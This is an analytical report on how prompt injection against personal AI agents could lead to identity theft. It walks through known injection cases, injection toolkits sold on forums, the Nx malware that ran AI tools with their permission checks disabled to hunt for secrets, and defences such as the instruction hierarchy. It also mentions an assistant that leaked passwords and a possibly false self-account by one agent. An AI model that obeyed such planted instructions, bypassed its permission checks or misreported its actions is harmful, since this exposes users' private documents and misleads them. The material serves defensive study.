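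A thief may prefer to try many people once instead of one person many times. If 10,000 people ask their agents to read a malicious file, and the average chance of success is 0.2%, the expected number of victims is 20. This is true even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number may then be further from 20. If everyone uses the same agent and model, the file could work on a large share of them or on nobody, and a thief who has tested it beforehand will have a good idea which.

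## How stolen files become identity theft, and why it could grow

To make money from a folder of stolen documents, someone has to pick out the useful ones, put together one person's details, pass a company's identity check, gain control of an account and move the money out before the bank or the victim reacts.

These steps take different skills, and different people often do them. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the dark web (sites that require special software and hide who uses them). Only 259 accounts had posted in both the bank fraud and money laundering communities, compared with about 892 expected if users had picked communities at random. Whoever steals a folder may therefore sell it instead of using it.

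### From a folder to a bank account

The thief first sorts the stolen files, since a household folder holds appliance manuals and old receipts as well as tax returns, and only a few files are useful. The thief then assembles a profile of one person, which criminals call "fullz", with a full name, current address, date of birth and government ID number, plus any supporting scans.

*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) reproduces a post by someone selling stolen personal records. The seller claimed to have broken into a US company that repairs people's credit records and taken the details of 29,000 to 30,000 people. For $5, a buyer would get a text file of one person's details, including the Social Security number, and scans of that person's documents. The scans were mostly credit reports, followed by driving licences and other IDs, then bills.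 Sellers have reason to exaggerate, but a thief could put together roughly the same package from a household folder.

The next step is to convince a company that the thief is the victim. A lender compares the details on an application with its own records and those of credit agencies. It may also ask for a photo of an identity document or live video of the applicant's face. Taking over an existing account avoids most of these checks, because the bank verified the real customer when it opened the account. The thief still has to log in or reset the password, which is much easier with control of the victim's email or phone number.

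Finally, the thief has to extract the money. A card works for purchases until the bank blocks it. With a bank balance or loan, the thief has to move the money elsewhere, often to the account of a money mule, a person who lets others pass stolen money through their account.

The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026) shows how common the main frauds are among people who asked this US nonprofit for help. The last column of the table gives each fraud's share of the 5,020 cases of misused personal information.

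| Fraud | What the thief needs | Main obstacles | Share of misuse cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Takeover of an existing account | A password or working session cookie, or enough personal details to answer security questions | Codes sent to the owner's phone, alerts about unusual activity | 50% |
| New card, loan or bank account | Name, address, date of birth and government number, sometimes with an ID scan or payslip | Checks on the application, live video | 37.9% |
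| Job in the victim's name | Name and Social Security number, sometimes with an identity document | Few automatic checks | 4.9% |
| Tax fraud, mostly false returns | Social Security number, date of birth and often last year's income | The tax office's checks, or a real return that arrives first | 3.2% |

What a thief takes also affects the type of fraud that follows. The Identity Theft Resource Center could trace 395 people's cases from the original theft to the misuse. Of the 157 people whose phone or computer an intruder had accessed, 87% then had an account taken over, since the intruder could use whatever the owner was logged in to. Of the 48 whose details came from a company's data breach, 62% had a new account opened in their name, the most common result in that group. These groups are small, and they include only people who knew how the theft had happened.

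A hijacked agent could produce either pattern. Tax returns and passport scans resemble the data stolen in a breach, while a spreadsheet of passwords or a browser's cookies would give the thief something closer to access to the device. A thief with both kinds of file could combine the frauds. The Identity Theft Resource Center heard from 158 people who had suffered both account takeover and new-account fraud. In many such cases, the thief controls the victim's email or phone account and can intercept the alerts that would have exposed the new application.

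### Where attempts fail

The same organisation recorded 317 cases of attempted fraud that somebody stopped. Applications for new accounts made up 62% of these, and attempted takeovers the rest. In 67% of the cases, the victim found out from the company that issued the account. Credit report checks caught another 8%, and paid monitoring services about 5%.

These cases suggest that banks and card companies catch more attempts than victims do, mostly at the application stage. The cases can't be used to estimate what share of all attempts fail, because people may never hear about a rejected application that used their details. Attempted tax and employment fraud rarely appears among the cases. The Identity Theft Resource Center attributes this to a lack of automatic checks, so it doesn't mean that few people try.

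LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026) draws on fraudsters' complaints. They had particular trouble with live face checks and with systems that examine an applicant's phone number, email address and device. One fraudster wrote of the newest tools for detecting faked video, "There is no bypass." LexisNexis sells fraud checks, so it has an interest in concluding that they work. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* describes criminals defeating some live video checks with software that imitates a camera.

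Stolen papers alone therefore get a thief through only some of the checks.

Getting the money out is also difficult, judging by what criminals discuss. In the Dread study, a typical post about laundering drew four comments, compared with two for posts about defrauding banks or forging documents. Sundriyal and colleagues think laundering draws more comments because it is complicated and people need help with it. That is plausible, although comment counts measure difficulty only indirectly, and much of the dealing probably happens in private messages.

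### The present extent of identity theft

Published figures range from a few thousand cases a year to tens of millions of victims, mainly because they count different things.

The most widely quoted US figure is the number of identity theft reports counted by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives the 2025 total as 1,358,253, 19.6% more than in 2024. Credit cards were the largest category, with 597,770 reports, and loans and leases were the next largest named type, with 210,030. Data-Z quotes the FTC's caution that its data comes from "unverified reports filed by consumers" and not from a survey.

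The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a much lower number, 31,675 complaints of identity theft, with losses of $185.8 million. It covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre and assigns each one a single crime type, so someone who reports a stolen identity and a fraudulent card payment might appear under card fraud. Another 67,456 complaints, with losses of $1.31 billion, fall under personal data breach, which includes the theft of an individual's confidential data. The identity theft count has risen quickly. It was 19,778 in 2023 and 21,403 in 2024, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

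In Britain, banks, retailers, phone companies and other organisations record fraud cases in a shared database run by the nonprofit Cifas. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, up 9% on a year earlier. It also reports nearly 40,000 account takeovers, which Cifas counts separately. The database can include cases that victims never reported, because companies make the entries. Some of the recorded cases are presumably attempts that a company blocked, since Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) credits its members with preventing £2.4 billion in losses in 2025.

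Surveys find far more victims than any complaint system does. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) estimated that 23.9 million people in the United States, about 9% of those aged 16 or over, had been victims in the previous year. Most had an existing account misused. Only about 1.6 million people, or 0.6% of that age group, had a new account opened in their name, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which ran the survey.

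| Source | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| FTC, as given by Experian | 2025 | 1,358,253 | Unverified reports of identity theft |
| FBI | 2025 | 31,675 | Internet crime complaints classed as identity theft |
| Identity Theft Resource Center | April 2025 to March 2026 | 5,020 | Misuse cases among people who asked for help |
| Cifas | January to June 2026 | Nearly 130,000 | UK identity fraud cases that organisations recorded, without takeovers |
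| Harrell and Thompson | 2021 | 23.9 million | Survey estimate of US victims of any type |

Much of the gap between the survey and the complaints comes from victims who only call their bank. In 2021, 67% of victims contacted a bank or card company, but 7% went to the police. People with larger losses may also be more likely to complain to the FBI. Losses average almost $5,900 in the FBI's identity theft complaints, compared with $880 among victims in the survey who lost money.

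Reports of identity theft are rising, but personal agents can't account for much of the increase so far. Claude Cowork, Muse and dots all came out in 2026, after the period covered by the FTC and FBI figures. None of these sources has a separate count of thefts that involved an agent.

### Why file access could add to the problem

One carrier file may work on many users of the same agent. Data theft from a company can also affect many people, and the seller on the forum claimed to have taken about 29,000 people's details from one company. But a hijacked agent can reach a household folder, which brings together papers that the victim's bank, employer and tax office each hold only some of.

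The agent can also sort the files for the attacker. Someone who breaks into a laptop has to search it or copy everything, while an agent can pick out the passport scan and send only that. The victim pays for this work through their subscription. This advantage may be modest, though, because sorting can't cost criminals much now if a seller can offer sorted records with scans for $5 each.

Completeness and freshness probably matter more. An old breach may contain a former address and an expired card, whereas a folder in daily use contains last month's bank statement, a recent payslip and the latest tax return. Most breached companies would also have no reason to hold the income figure that helps with US tax fraud. Recent UK figures suggest that accurate details are becoming more useful to fraudsters. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that in the first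 half of 2026, impersonation using the victim's real address rose 12%, while cases involving a false identity fell 35%. The forum seller also advertised the stolen records as "fresh".

A scheduled task, such as the weekly recap in Copilot Cowork, could repeat the theft. Each run could send out that week's new documents, and the user might not notice until the fraud began.

The closest existing parallel to a hijacked agent is unauthorised access to a phone or computer. The Identity Theft Resource Center found that this rose from 15.3% to 27.2% of the cases in which someone's information was exposed, while scams fell from 43.1% to 36.1%. Scam victims can usually describe the call or message that fooled them, but people whose devices were accessed often can't say how or when it happened. Someone whose agent was hijacked would be in much the same position. The figures don't link the rise to AI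 agents, but they do suggest that theft without the victim's participation can become common quickly.

### The price of an identity

Stealing more identities from agents may not create many more victims if criminals can already buy as many as they can use, and prices for stolen identities suggest that they can.

Techlicious reports that the security companies NordVPN and NordStellar studied almost 75,000 dark web listings from January 2025 to February 2026. In those listings, a US identity package with a Social Security number, date of birth and address cost about $35. The Independent's *How your entire identity could be sold for £30* covers a smaller study, in which AMLTRIX, a group of anti-money-laundering specialists, examined 25 marketplaces in December 2025.

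Years of large breaches have flooded the market with stolen data and pushed prices down, according to both SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* and Biometric Update's *Eurail breach exposes passport data fuels dark web identity trade*.

| Item | Asking price | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Phone number, address or similar record | $1–$4 | SOCRadar |
| US details with scanned documents, from one forum seller | $5 | *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* |
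| US identity package | About $35 | Techlicious |
| Passport scan | $35 | Techlicious |
| Driving licence scan | $50 | Techlicious |
| Full US identity profile | $45–$100 | Biometric Update |
| UK identity pack with ID scan and selfie | From £30 | The Independent |
| UK business bank account that has passed identity checks | £900–£2,000 | The Independent |

These are asking prices, and some listings are scams aimed at other criminals. Still, several groups looked at different markets and found that a person's details cost less than a tank of petrol.

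New stolen data appears to lead to new victims even when plenty is already for sale, so a low price doesn't prove that extra data is harmless. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) compared US survey estimates of identity theft before and after 19 breaches, or clusters of breaches, that each exposed at least ten million records. After a delay of one or two months, the number of victims rose by roughly 175,000 to 190,000 a month. The same comparison around months without such a breach found no significant rise. The survey didn't run every year, so the researchers had to estimate many of the monthly figures.

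But the number of victims per stolen record has fallen sharply. For the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, which exposed about 147 million people, Alkarmi and colleagues estimated between 1.08 million and 6.95 million victims, or 0.7% to 4.7% of those exposed.

Both ends of that range are uncertain. The lower estimate attributes an entire national increase to one breach. The upper estimate comes from a model of how stolen records lose value over time. That model also gives 171.8 million victims for a 2009 breach of about 130 million records. The downward trend is more believable than the exact percentages, because the supply of stolen records grew enormously over the period and the number of victims did not grow in proportion.

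### Checks and money mules as the bottleneck

The same price lists suggest that verified accounts are scarcer than identity documents. A verified UK business account costs at least thirty times as much as an identity pack with a scan and a selfie. Few people would pay that much more if the pack were enough to open such an account easily. The comparison isn't exact, since a business account allows larger payments and the seller may also have had to set up a company. But it is consistent with the fraudsters' complaints about live checks. It also fits the 69% rise in cases linked to money mules that Cifas recorded in the first half of 2026, which implies strong demand for accounts that can receive stolen money.

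If a shortage of accounts and money mules is what limits fraud, documents stolen from agents would mostly replace those criminals now buy. Different people would become victims, but the number of victims would barely change.

The argument is weaker for frauds that avoid the bottleneck. A worker who uses somebody else's Social Security number to get a job receives ordinary wages and doesn't need a mule. The Identity Theft Resource Center found that this kind of fraud accounts for 40% of misuse cases involving children and dependants, whose details often appear on a parent's tax return. Account takeovers avoid the application checks, because a thief with a working password or cookie can use an account that has already passed them. This is one reason to think stolen logins would increase fraud more than stolen passport scans would.

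AI might also ease the bottleneck by producing better fake documents and video. The Dread discussions, which run to January 2026, contain little sign of this. Sundriyal and colleagues found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI tools, but only three were in the community about banks and five in the one about laundering. Skilled criminals may be ahead of what forums discuss, and these models have improved considerably since then.

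### Blocking an attack for everyone

A company that runs an agent on its own servers can close an attack route for every user with one update, whereas nobody has a comparable way to withdraw a breached database from sale. The company may also be able to spot the same carrier file in thousands of sessions, which no individual user could do.

But such updates can take months. Microsoft took eight weeks to confirm a fix for the two-way attack on Copilot Cowork, Perplexity needed 114 days for Comet, and Claude Cowork's upload route was still open almost three months after the first report. In all three cases, researchers had given the company a detailed report. A criminal would not report the flaw, so the company would first have to notice the thefts.

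Hed Kovetz, the security expert CBS News interviewed, believes large technology companies rushed their personal agents to market without enough security. If so, more of these routes may still be open. People who run OpenClaw on their own computers also have to install each fix themselves.

Blocking an attack can't recover documents that have already been stolen, but it limits how many people the attack reaches. It therefore helps most against a single file that spreads widely, and least against a thief who takes a few people's documents at a time without attracting attention.

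### An illustration of the number of victims

A simple calculation shows how these arguments combine:

Victims per year = users × share exposed × attack success × share whose identity papers are taken × share then defrauded

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. "Exposed" means that a person's agent reads a malicious carrier file during the year. Each later share applies only to the people left after the previous step.

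| Input | Lower case | Higher case | What is known |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million | Only a rough order of magnitude, and not how many have given an agent their private papers |
| Share exposed | 0.1% | 1% | Unknown |
| Attack success | 10% | 30% | From 0% to 100% in tests, but unknown for the files criminals would use |
| Share whose identity papers are taken | 50% | 50% | Unknown, and dependent on the access each user has granted |
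| Share then defrauded | 5% | 5% | Unknown for papers taken from agents, with 0.7–4.7% estimated for Equifax |
| **Victims per year** | **25** | **750** | |

In the lower case, 10,000 people's agents read a malicious file and 1,000 of those agents follow its instructions. The thieves get 500 sets of identity papers and defraud 25 people. In the higher case, 100,000 people's agents read a malicious file and 30,000 follow its instructions. The thieves get 15,000 sets of papers and defraud 750 people.

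Even 750 victims would be about 0.06% of the identity theft reports that the FTC received in 2025. Attackers would need about 543,000 successful attacks a year to add 1% to that total, or about 13,600 people, assuming the last two shares stay the same. They would have to hijack the agents of more than 5% of the ten million users.

The result could still be far off because the inputs are multiplied together. Attack success is 30% in the higher case, so it can't rise much more than threefold, and the share whose papers are taken can at most double. Exposure could be a hundred times higher, or close to zero. The share then defrauded could also be much higher. The Equifax figure comes from a breach so large that criminals could never have used every record, and they might use a much larger share of a few hundred complete, current sets of papers.

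The formula also counts one victim per user, although a tax return can expose a spouse and children. It gives an average, but if most users have the same agent, there could be almost no victims for several years and then thousands in one year.

Prices give a rough idea of whether the theft would be worth an attacker's time. At $5 to $35 a set, the papers would sell for $2,500 to $17,500 in the lower case, which is poor pay for a skilled attacker, and for $75,000 to $525,000 in the higher case. But SOCRadar puts the price of access to a single corporate network as high as six figures, so an attacker who is good at hijacking agents may earn more by targeting the ones people use at work.

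## What has been observed outside tests

Nobody knows how many personal agents have read a malicious file, or how many have followed the instructions in one. Security companies have found malicious instructions on public web pages and injection tools for sale on criminal forums, but neither finding shows that anyone lost data. Criminals have also used AI agents in thefts and have stolen the credentials that agents store, mostly without prompt injection. No public case appears to confirm that a hijacked personal agent led to identity theft.

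### Malicious instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot of the archive contains two to three billion pages. Google used software to find pages with stock phrases such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to assess whether each phrase looked out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the early matches were false alarms, such as articles that quoted injections to explain them.

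Many of the genuine instructions were harmless or self-serving. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, some were meant to add context to AI summaries, and others promoted a business over its competitors. One was designed to drive agents away by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A few were for stealing data, but they were crude, and the example Google published was a website owner's experiment. Several sites had commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

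Google found no significant use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no page counts, so the rise could mean a handful of sites or thousands.

The search method may partly explain why these attacks look crude. A search for stock phrases misses instructions written to fit their surroundings, like the fake preview service in PromptArmor's skill file. The archive also doesn't contain private emails, calendar invitations or shared folders, through which many outside documents reach a household, so it is better evidence about web pages than about files.

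Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026. Four were attempts to make an agent spend money, through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 PayPal payment. Three were meant to get favourable treatment for a betting site, a spa and a job candidate. Two were meant to make the agent destroy data, and two to make it produce useless output, in one case the word "cabbage" five million times. Only one, a line in the footer of a personal website, was meant to obtain private information, in this case a company's contact details.

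Unit 42 rated that request "critical", its highest severity level. It bases its ratings on what an instruction asks for, because it has little information about which instructions succeed.

The most professional example, separate from the twelve, was a scam page selling "military glasses". It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews ads to approve it. The criminal purpose is clear, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled an ad checker in real use.

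The security company Forcepoint found ten more examples, which its researcher Sewani described in April 2026 in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They included attempts to delete a backup folder, redirect visitors and obtain a donation. One was an attempt to obtain a secret API key, the kind of credential a program uses to access a paid service. The same text included an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, a flag is the hidden text that contestants try to find, so that page may have been a puzzle.

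Sewani treats all ten as attacks, and suspects organised tooling because some of the wording recurs on different sites. The repetition could also come from people copying jokes, and one of the ten was in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Adding the two companies' totals would count at least one site twice, because both include the site with the request for $5,000.

Stronger evidence of an organised effort came in July. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Hidden text told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site used search keywords to attract agents looking for help with the software, and it offered the same fake licence to human visitors. Zscaler linked it to nine similar sites through a GitHub account. One was the running-shoe site that Unit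 42 had listed as a separate case.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested. This shows that the page could work on an agent able to spend money, but not that it had worked on any agent outside the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

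A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included text for AI systems claiming that it was the official address. None of the 26 models accepted this claim when they also had the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A user who asked such an assistant for the login page could reach a thief's site, although the agent would not have sent any files.

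### Injection tools for sale

Criminals can now buy software that generates prompt injections. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security company Proofpoint, examines tools advertised on closed criminal forums in 2026. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, and sellers were also planning malicious advertisements.

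The PDF example is similar to the attack on a household folder. It looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement, but contains an instruction to send all the user's spreadsheets to an outside email address. No malware scanner flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many scanners at once. But Proofpoint wasn't sure the attack would work, because the seller had put the instruction in a part of the PDF that an agent might never read. Another version used white text on a white page, and text extractors tend to pass that kind of text on.

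The calendar tool hides its instruction in a meeting agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an agent may then read it while summarising the day. The example instruction was to upload financial data and then delete the instruction itself. An advertisement contained a request for passwords from local files in the text description of an image, which most visitors never see.

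These tools show that some criminals expect a market for file theft through agents, but not that the tools work, since someone can sell a PDF generator without ever having used it to steal files. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had not yet found evidence of specific attacks that used the tools, and that the activity so far consisted of exploring and testing.

Proofpoint thinks most criminals have had little reason to change methods because tricking people still works well. The low price of stolen identities fits this view. If scanned documents sell for $5, a thief would have to steal many of them to recover a $150 subscription, although spreadsheets and passwords may be worth more.

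### The Nx compromise

The best-documented real theft involving AI agents on victims' own computers happened in August 2025. It involved Nx, a set of software packages that programmers use to build large projects and install about six million times a week. Strumpflohner (2025), writing for Nx in *S1ngularity*, explains that an attacker exploited a mistake in the project's automated checks. The attacker proposed a code change with commands in its title, and the checking system ran them. This eventually gave the attacker the key for publishing new versions of Nx.

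On August 26, the attacker used the key to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. When a programmer installed one, it ran a script that collected passwords and access keys. The script also checked whether the programmer had the AI tools Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q installed. If it found any, it started them with their permission checks turned off and asked them to list files that might contain secrets. The script then published the stolen data on a public page in the victim's GitHub account.

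According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Wiz collected data from over a thousand of these cases and could see how well the AI tools had performed.

The AI part of the attack stole data in under a quarter of cases. Only about half of the victims had one of the AI tools installed, and some of those copies lacked credit or a working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could open stopped almost another quarter. In many other cases, the tool searched only the folder containing Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

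The attacker tried at least three versions of the request within those few hours. One described the search as an authorised security test, and that wording seems to have made refusals more common.

Wiz found more than 20,000 stolen files from 225 users, but they contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The whole incident exposed more than 2,000 working secrets, so ordinary code leaked most of them. The attacker then used stolen GitHub keys to make public more than 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts.

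The malware was already running with the programmer's permissions and gave the AI tool an instruction directly, as the programmer would have done, so this was not prompt injection through a file. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't have helped, because the instruction arrived as a user's request. The refusals show, however, that a model can still reject such a request because of what it asks for.

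The incident shows that criminals see an installed agent as a way to search a victim's disk. They were looking for programmers' keys and cryptocurrency wallets rather than tax returns. Most of the working secrets in the files the AI tools found were for AI services and cloud computing, and Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data. The low success rate was recorded more than a year ago, and current agents are much better at long file searches.

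Attackers can also use their own agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a team of agents to obtain other people's credentials. The victims of such an attack don't need to have an agent, so it is weak evidence of the danger of giving one access to files.

### Malicious skills and stolen agent credentials

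OpenClaw users add skills and other extensions written by strangers, and some are malicious. In early 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* reported the discovery of hundreds of malicious OpenClaw add-ons for cryptocurrency trading. By July the problem extended beyond OpenClaw. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

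A malicious skill is prompt injection if its text causes the model to collect files and send them out, as in the attack PromptArmor demonstrated. If the skill includes a program that steals passwords when the agent or the user runs it, that program is ordinary malware. A single skill can do both. The figure of "hundreds" is a count of skills that doesn't separate these types or show how many people installed one or lost anything.

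Malware has also stolen the credentials that OpenClaw stores. Infostealers copy passwords, cookies and selected files from an infected computer and send them to a criminal. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, described one in which the malware copied a user's OpenClaw folder. The stolen files included the user's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and a gateway token, a secret that proves a program has permission to give the agent instructions. They also included soul.md, which contains the agent's principles and rules of behaviour (The Hacker News, 2026).

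The malware collected files by type and folder name, and probably wasn't targeting OpenClaw in particular. Hudson Rock thinks it picked up the agent's files by chance. The company expects criminals to write dedicated tools to steal such files, as they have for data from the Chrome browser and the messaging app Telegram.

A gateway token could be more useful to an identity thief than a single document. If the victim's OpenClaw accepts connections from the internet, a thief with the token can connect to it remotely. The thief could then ask for the passport scan directly, without a carrier file, and the agent would likely treat the request as its user's. Hudson Rock showed that malware stole the token, but did not show that anyone used it this way. The theft wasn't prompt injection, since the malware copied the files without giving the agent any instructions.

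### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose secrets even when nobody is trying to steal them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered several such cases reported by NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses. In one, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords) and exposed live passwords.

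This resembles the careless handling of secrets that Niu and colleagues measured. The user's request was honest and no outsider had planted instructions, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing. Such cases belong in an estimate of how often agents expose data, but including them in a count of attacks would overstate criminal activity.

It is harder to tell afterwards whether an agent put a password in the wrong place by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, since the result looks the same. The agent's own explanation may not settle which it was. NordLayer's assistant acknowledged the leak, but a model can also generate a false but plausible account of what it did, as Reece thinks Muse did.

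| What happened | Source of the AI's instruction | Prompt injection through content? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on web pages | Text on the page | Yes, if an agent obeyed | No confirmed victim |
| Injection tools for sale | Text in an email, PDF, invitation or web page | Yes, if an agent obeyed | No known attack by August 2026 |
| Nx compromise | Malware on the victim's computer | No | More than 1,700 users' secrets exposed |
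| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | The add-on's text, if it used the model at all | Depends on the add-on | Hundreds of add-ons, unknown number of victims |
| Theft of OpenClaw credentials | None | No | One user's token and agent files stolen |
| Leaks reported by NordLayer | The user's ordinary request | No | Live passwords exposed |

Among these cases, the clear examples of prompt injection have no confirmed victims, and the incidents with confirmed losses involved something else, so Nx does not prove that malicious documents are already being used to steal people's files. But victims of prompt injection can also be harder to find. The Nx malware published stolen data on public pages, where Wiz could count it, whereas a document that gets an agent to send one file to a private server leaves no such public record.

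### No confirmed case of identity theft

As of November 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of identity theft traced to a hijacked personal agent in court records, AI incident databases, regulators' announcements or reports from victim-support organizations.

To confirm a case of identity theft through prompt injection, an investigator would have to find the file that carried the injected instructions, show that the agent read it and then sent identity papers to an outsider, and connect those papers to a later fraud. The demonstrations against Cowork, Copilot Cowork and Comet stop at the theft of test files. Ordinary identity theft cases start with a fraudulent loan or a hijacked account, and investigators seldom trace them back to the original theft.

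The Identity Theft Resource Center could determine how the thief got the victim's information in only about 8% of its misuse cases. Someone whose agent uploaded a file without telling them would probably not know how the thief got it.

Large organisations can also fail to notice that their data has been stolen. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx compromise, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it, although their secrets had been on public pages where Nx had already left warnings for the users concerned. Households have no security team, and a company is unlikely to tell them that a payslip has been stolen.

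### Why the source is hard to trace

A passport scan may be in the owner's Downloads folder, a mortgage broker's mailbox, a landlord's filing system and an employer's personnel records. When a thief uses it, the victim can't tell which copy leaked. A recent breach at a company that held the scan will usually seem the most likely source, and sometimes it will be. If the stolen document existed only in the agent's folder, that would be better evidence that the agent leaked it, but most identity papers are useful because people send copies to institutions.

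Delay and resale make it even harder to trace identity theft to a prompt injection. The person who steals a folder may sell it to someone who applies for a loan months later. By then, the victim may have deleted the document that contained the instruction and the session in which the agent read it. The buyer may not know how the seller obtained the folder, so even an arrest for the loan fraud might not reveal that an agent was involved.

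A complete log of the agent's actions would help a great deal, but the victim may not have one. Some logs also leave out the important part, as Copilot Cowork's did. If the agent runs in the cloud, the most useful records may be on the provider's servers. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would need to have kept the logs and know what to look for. Some attackers also try to remove the evidence, as in Proofpoint's calendar example, where the instruction included its own deletion.

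Official statistics wouldn't show a case even if the victim suspected the agent. The FTC and FBI publish their figures by type of crime, and neither has a category for hijacked agents. A victim could mention the agent in a written description, but the published totals wouldn't include that detail.

The absence of a known case proves little, as a rough calculation shows. The FTC received about 270 identity theft reports for every misuse case that the Identity Theft Resource Center handled. If agents led to 750 victims a year, the higher figure in the earlier illustration, and those victims sought help at the same rate, the centre would see about three of them. If it traced 8% of those cases, it would trace about 0.2 a year on average, so most likely none in a given year. Even a traced case might show only that someone had accessed the victim's computer.

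If there were 13,600 victims, enough to add 1% to the FTC's total, the centre would see about 50 cases and trace about four. A lack of any reported cases would then be more surprising, though still possible if nobody thought to ask about agents. These numbers are approximate because the two bodies cover slightly different periods and count cases differently. They suggest that the public record fits with no victims or several hundred, and less well with many thousands.

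An attack on that scale might also come to light because thieves would have to send the carrier file to a very large number of people, and security companies such as Proofpoint examine malicious email.

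## Training models to resist, and screening what they read

A developer can try to stop an agent from obeying malicious files by training the model to ignore instructions it finds in files, or by using a separate program to hold back suspicious files before the model reads them. Both methods work well against attacks that resemble known ones, but much less well against an attacker who keeps revising an attack until it gets through.

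### Marking file text as data

The simplest defence changes how the agent's program presents text to the model, without changing the model itself. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the file's contents so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

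Neither version blocks any files, and both add only a little text at each step. But a marker shows where text came from, not whether the user would want the model to act on it. The model may also ignore the marker, as Ye and colleagues found with labels.

Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to respect the markers. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) explains that each training example has an instruction section and a data section, with a second instruction planted in the data. StruQ trains the model to answer only the instruction in the instruction section. SecAlign also shows the model a response to the planted instruction as an example of what to avoid.

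### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict, because models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. OpenAI's current ranking puts its own standing instructions first, then those of the app's developer, then the user's, and finally anything in the output of a tool, including the contents of files.

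*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely. The set of allowed responses starts as all possible responses and is updated for each source in order of rank. If B is the current set and C is the set of responses that satisfy the next source's instructions, the new set is B ∩ C, the responses in both. If no response is in both, the set stays as B and the model ignores that source.

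This rule doesn't stop an attacker who asks for something extra. A three-line summary that ends with "pelican" satisfies both the guest's request and the cottage owner's hidden sentence, so under this rule alone the model should add the word. Similarly, an agent asked to sort a folder can do so and also follow a hidden instruction to upload a passport scan. The rule blocks the extra step only if a higher-ranking source forbids it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but the model still has to recognise them as malicious.

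Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions. For example, the model might receive a high-ranking instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" and a lower-ranking message meant to make it write something else. Another model writes the lower-ranking message, tries it on the model in training and revises it. A short program then checks the answer. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a wrong answer means the model followed the wrong source, not that the task was too hard.

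A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing everything. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the model's helpfulness score in safety-related conversations was 61% instead of 77%.

After the full training, the model resisted 100% of the attacks in an OpenAI set of fixed prompt injections, up from 44%. On an outside benchmark, it improved only from 88% to 91%. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

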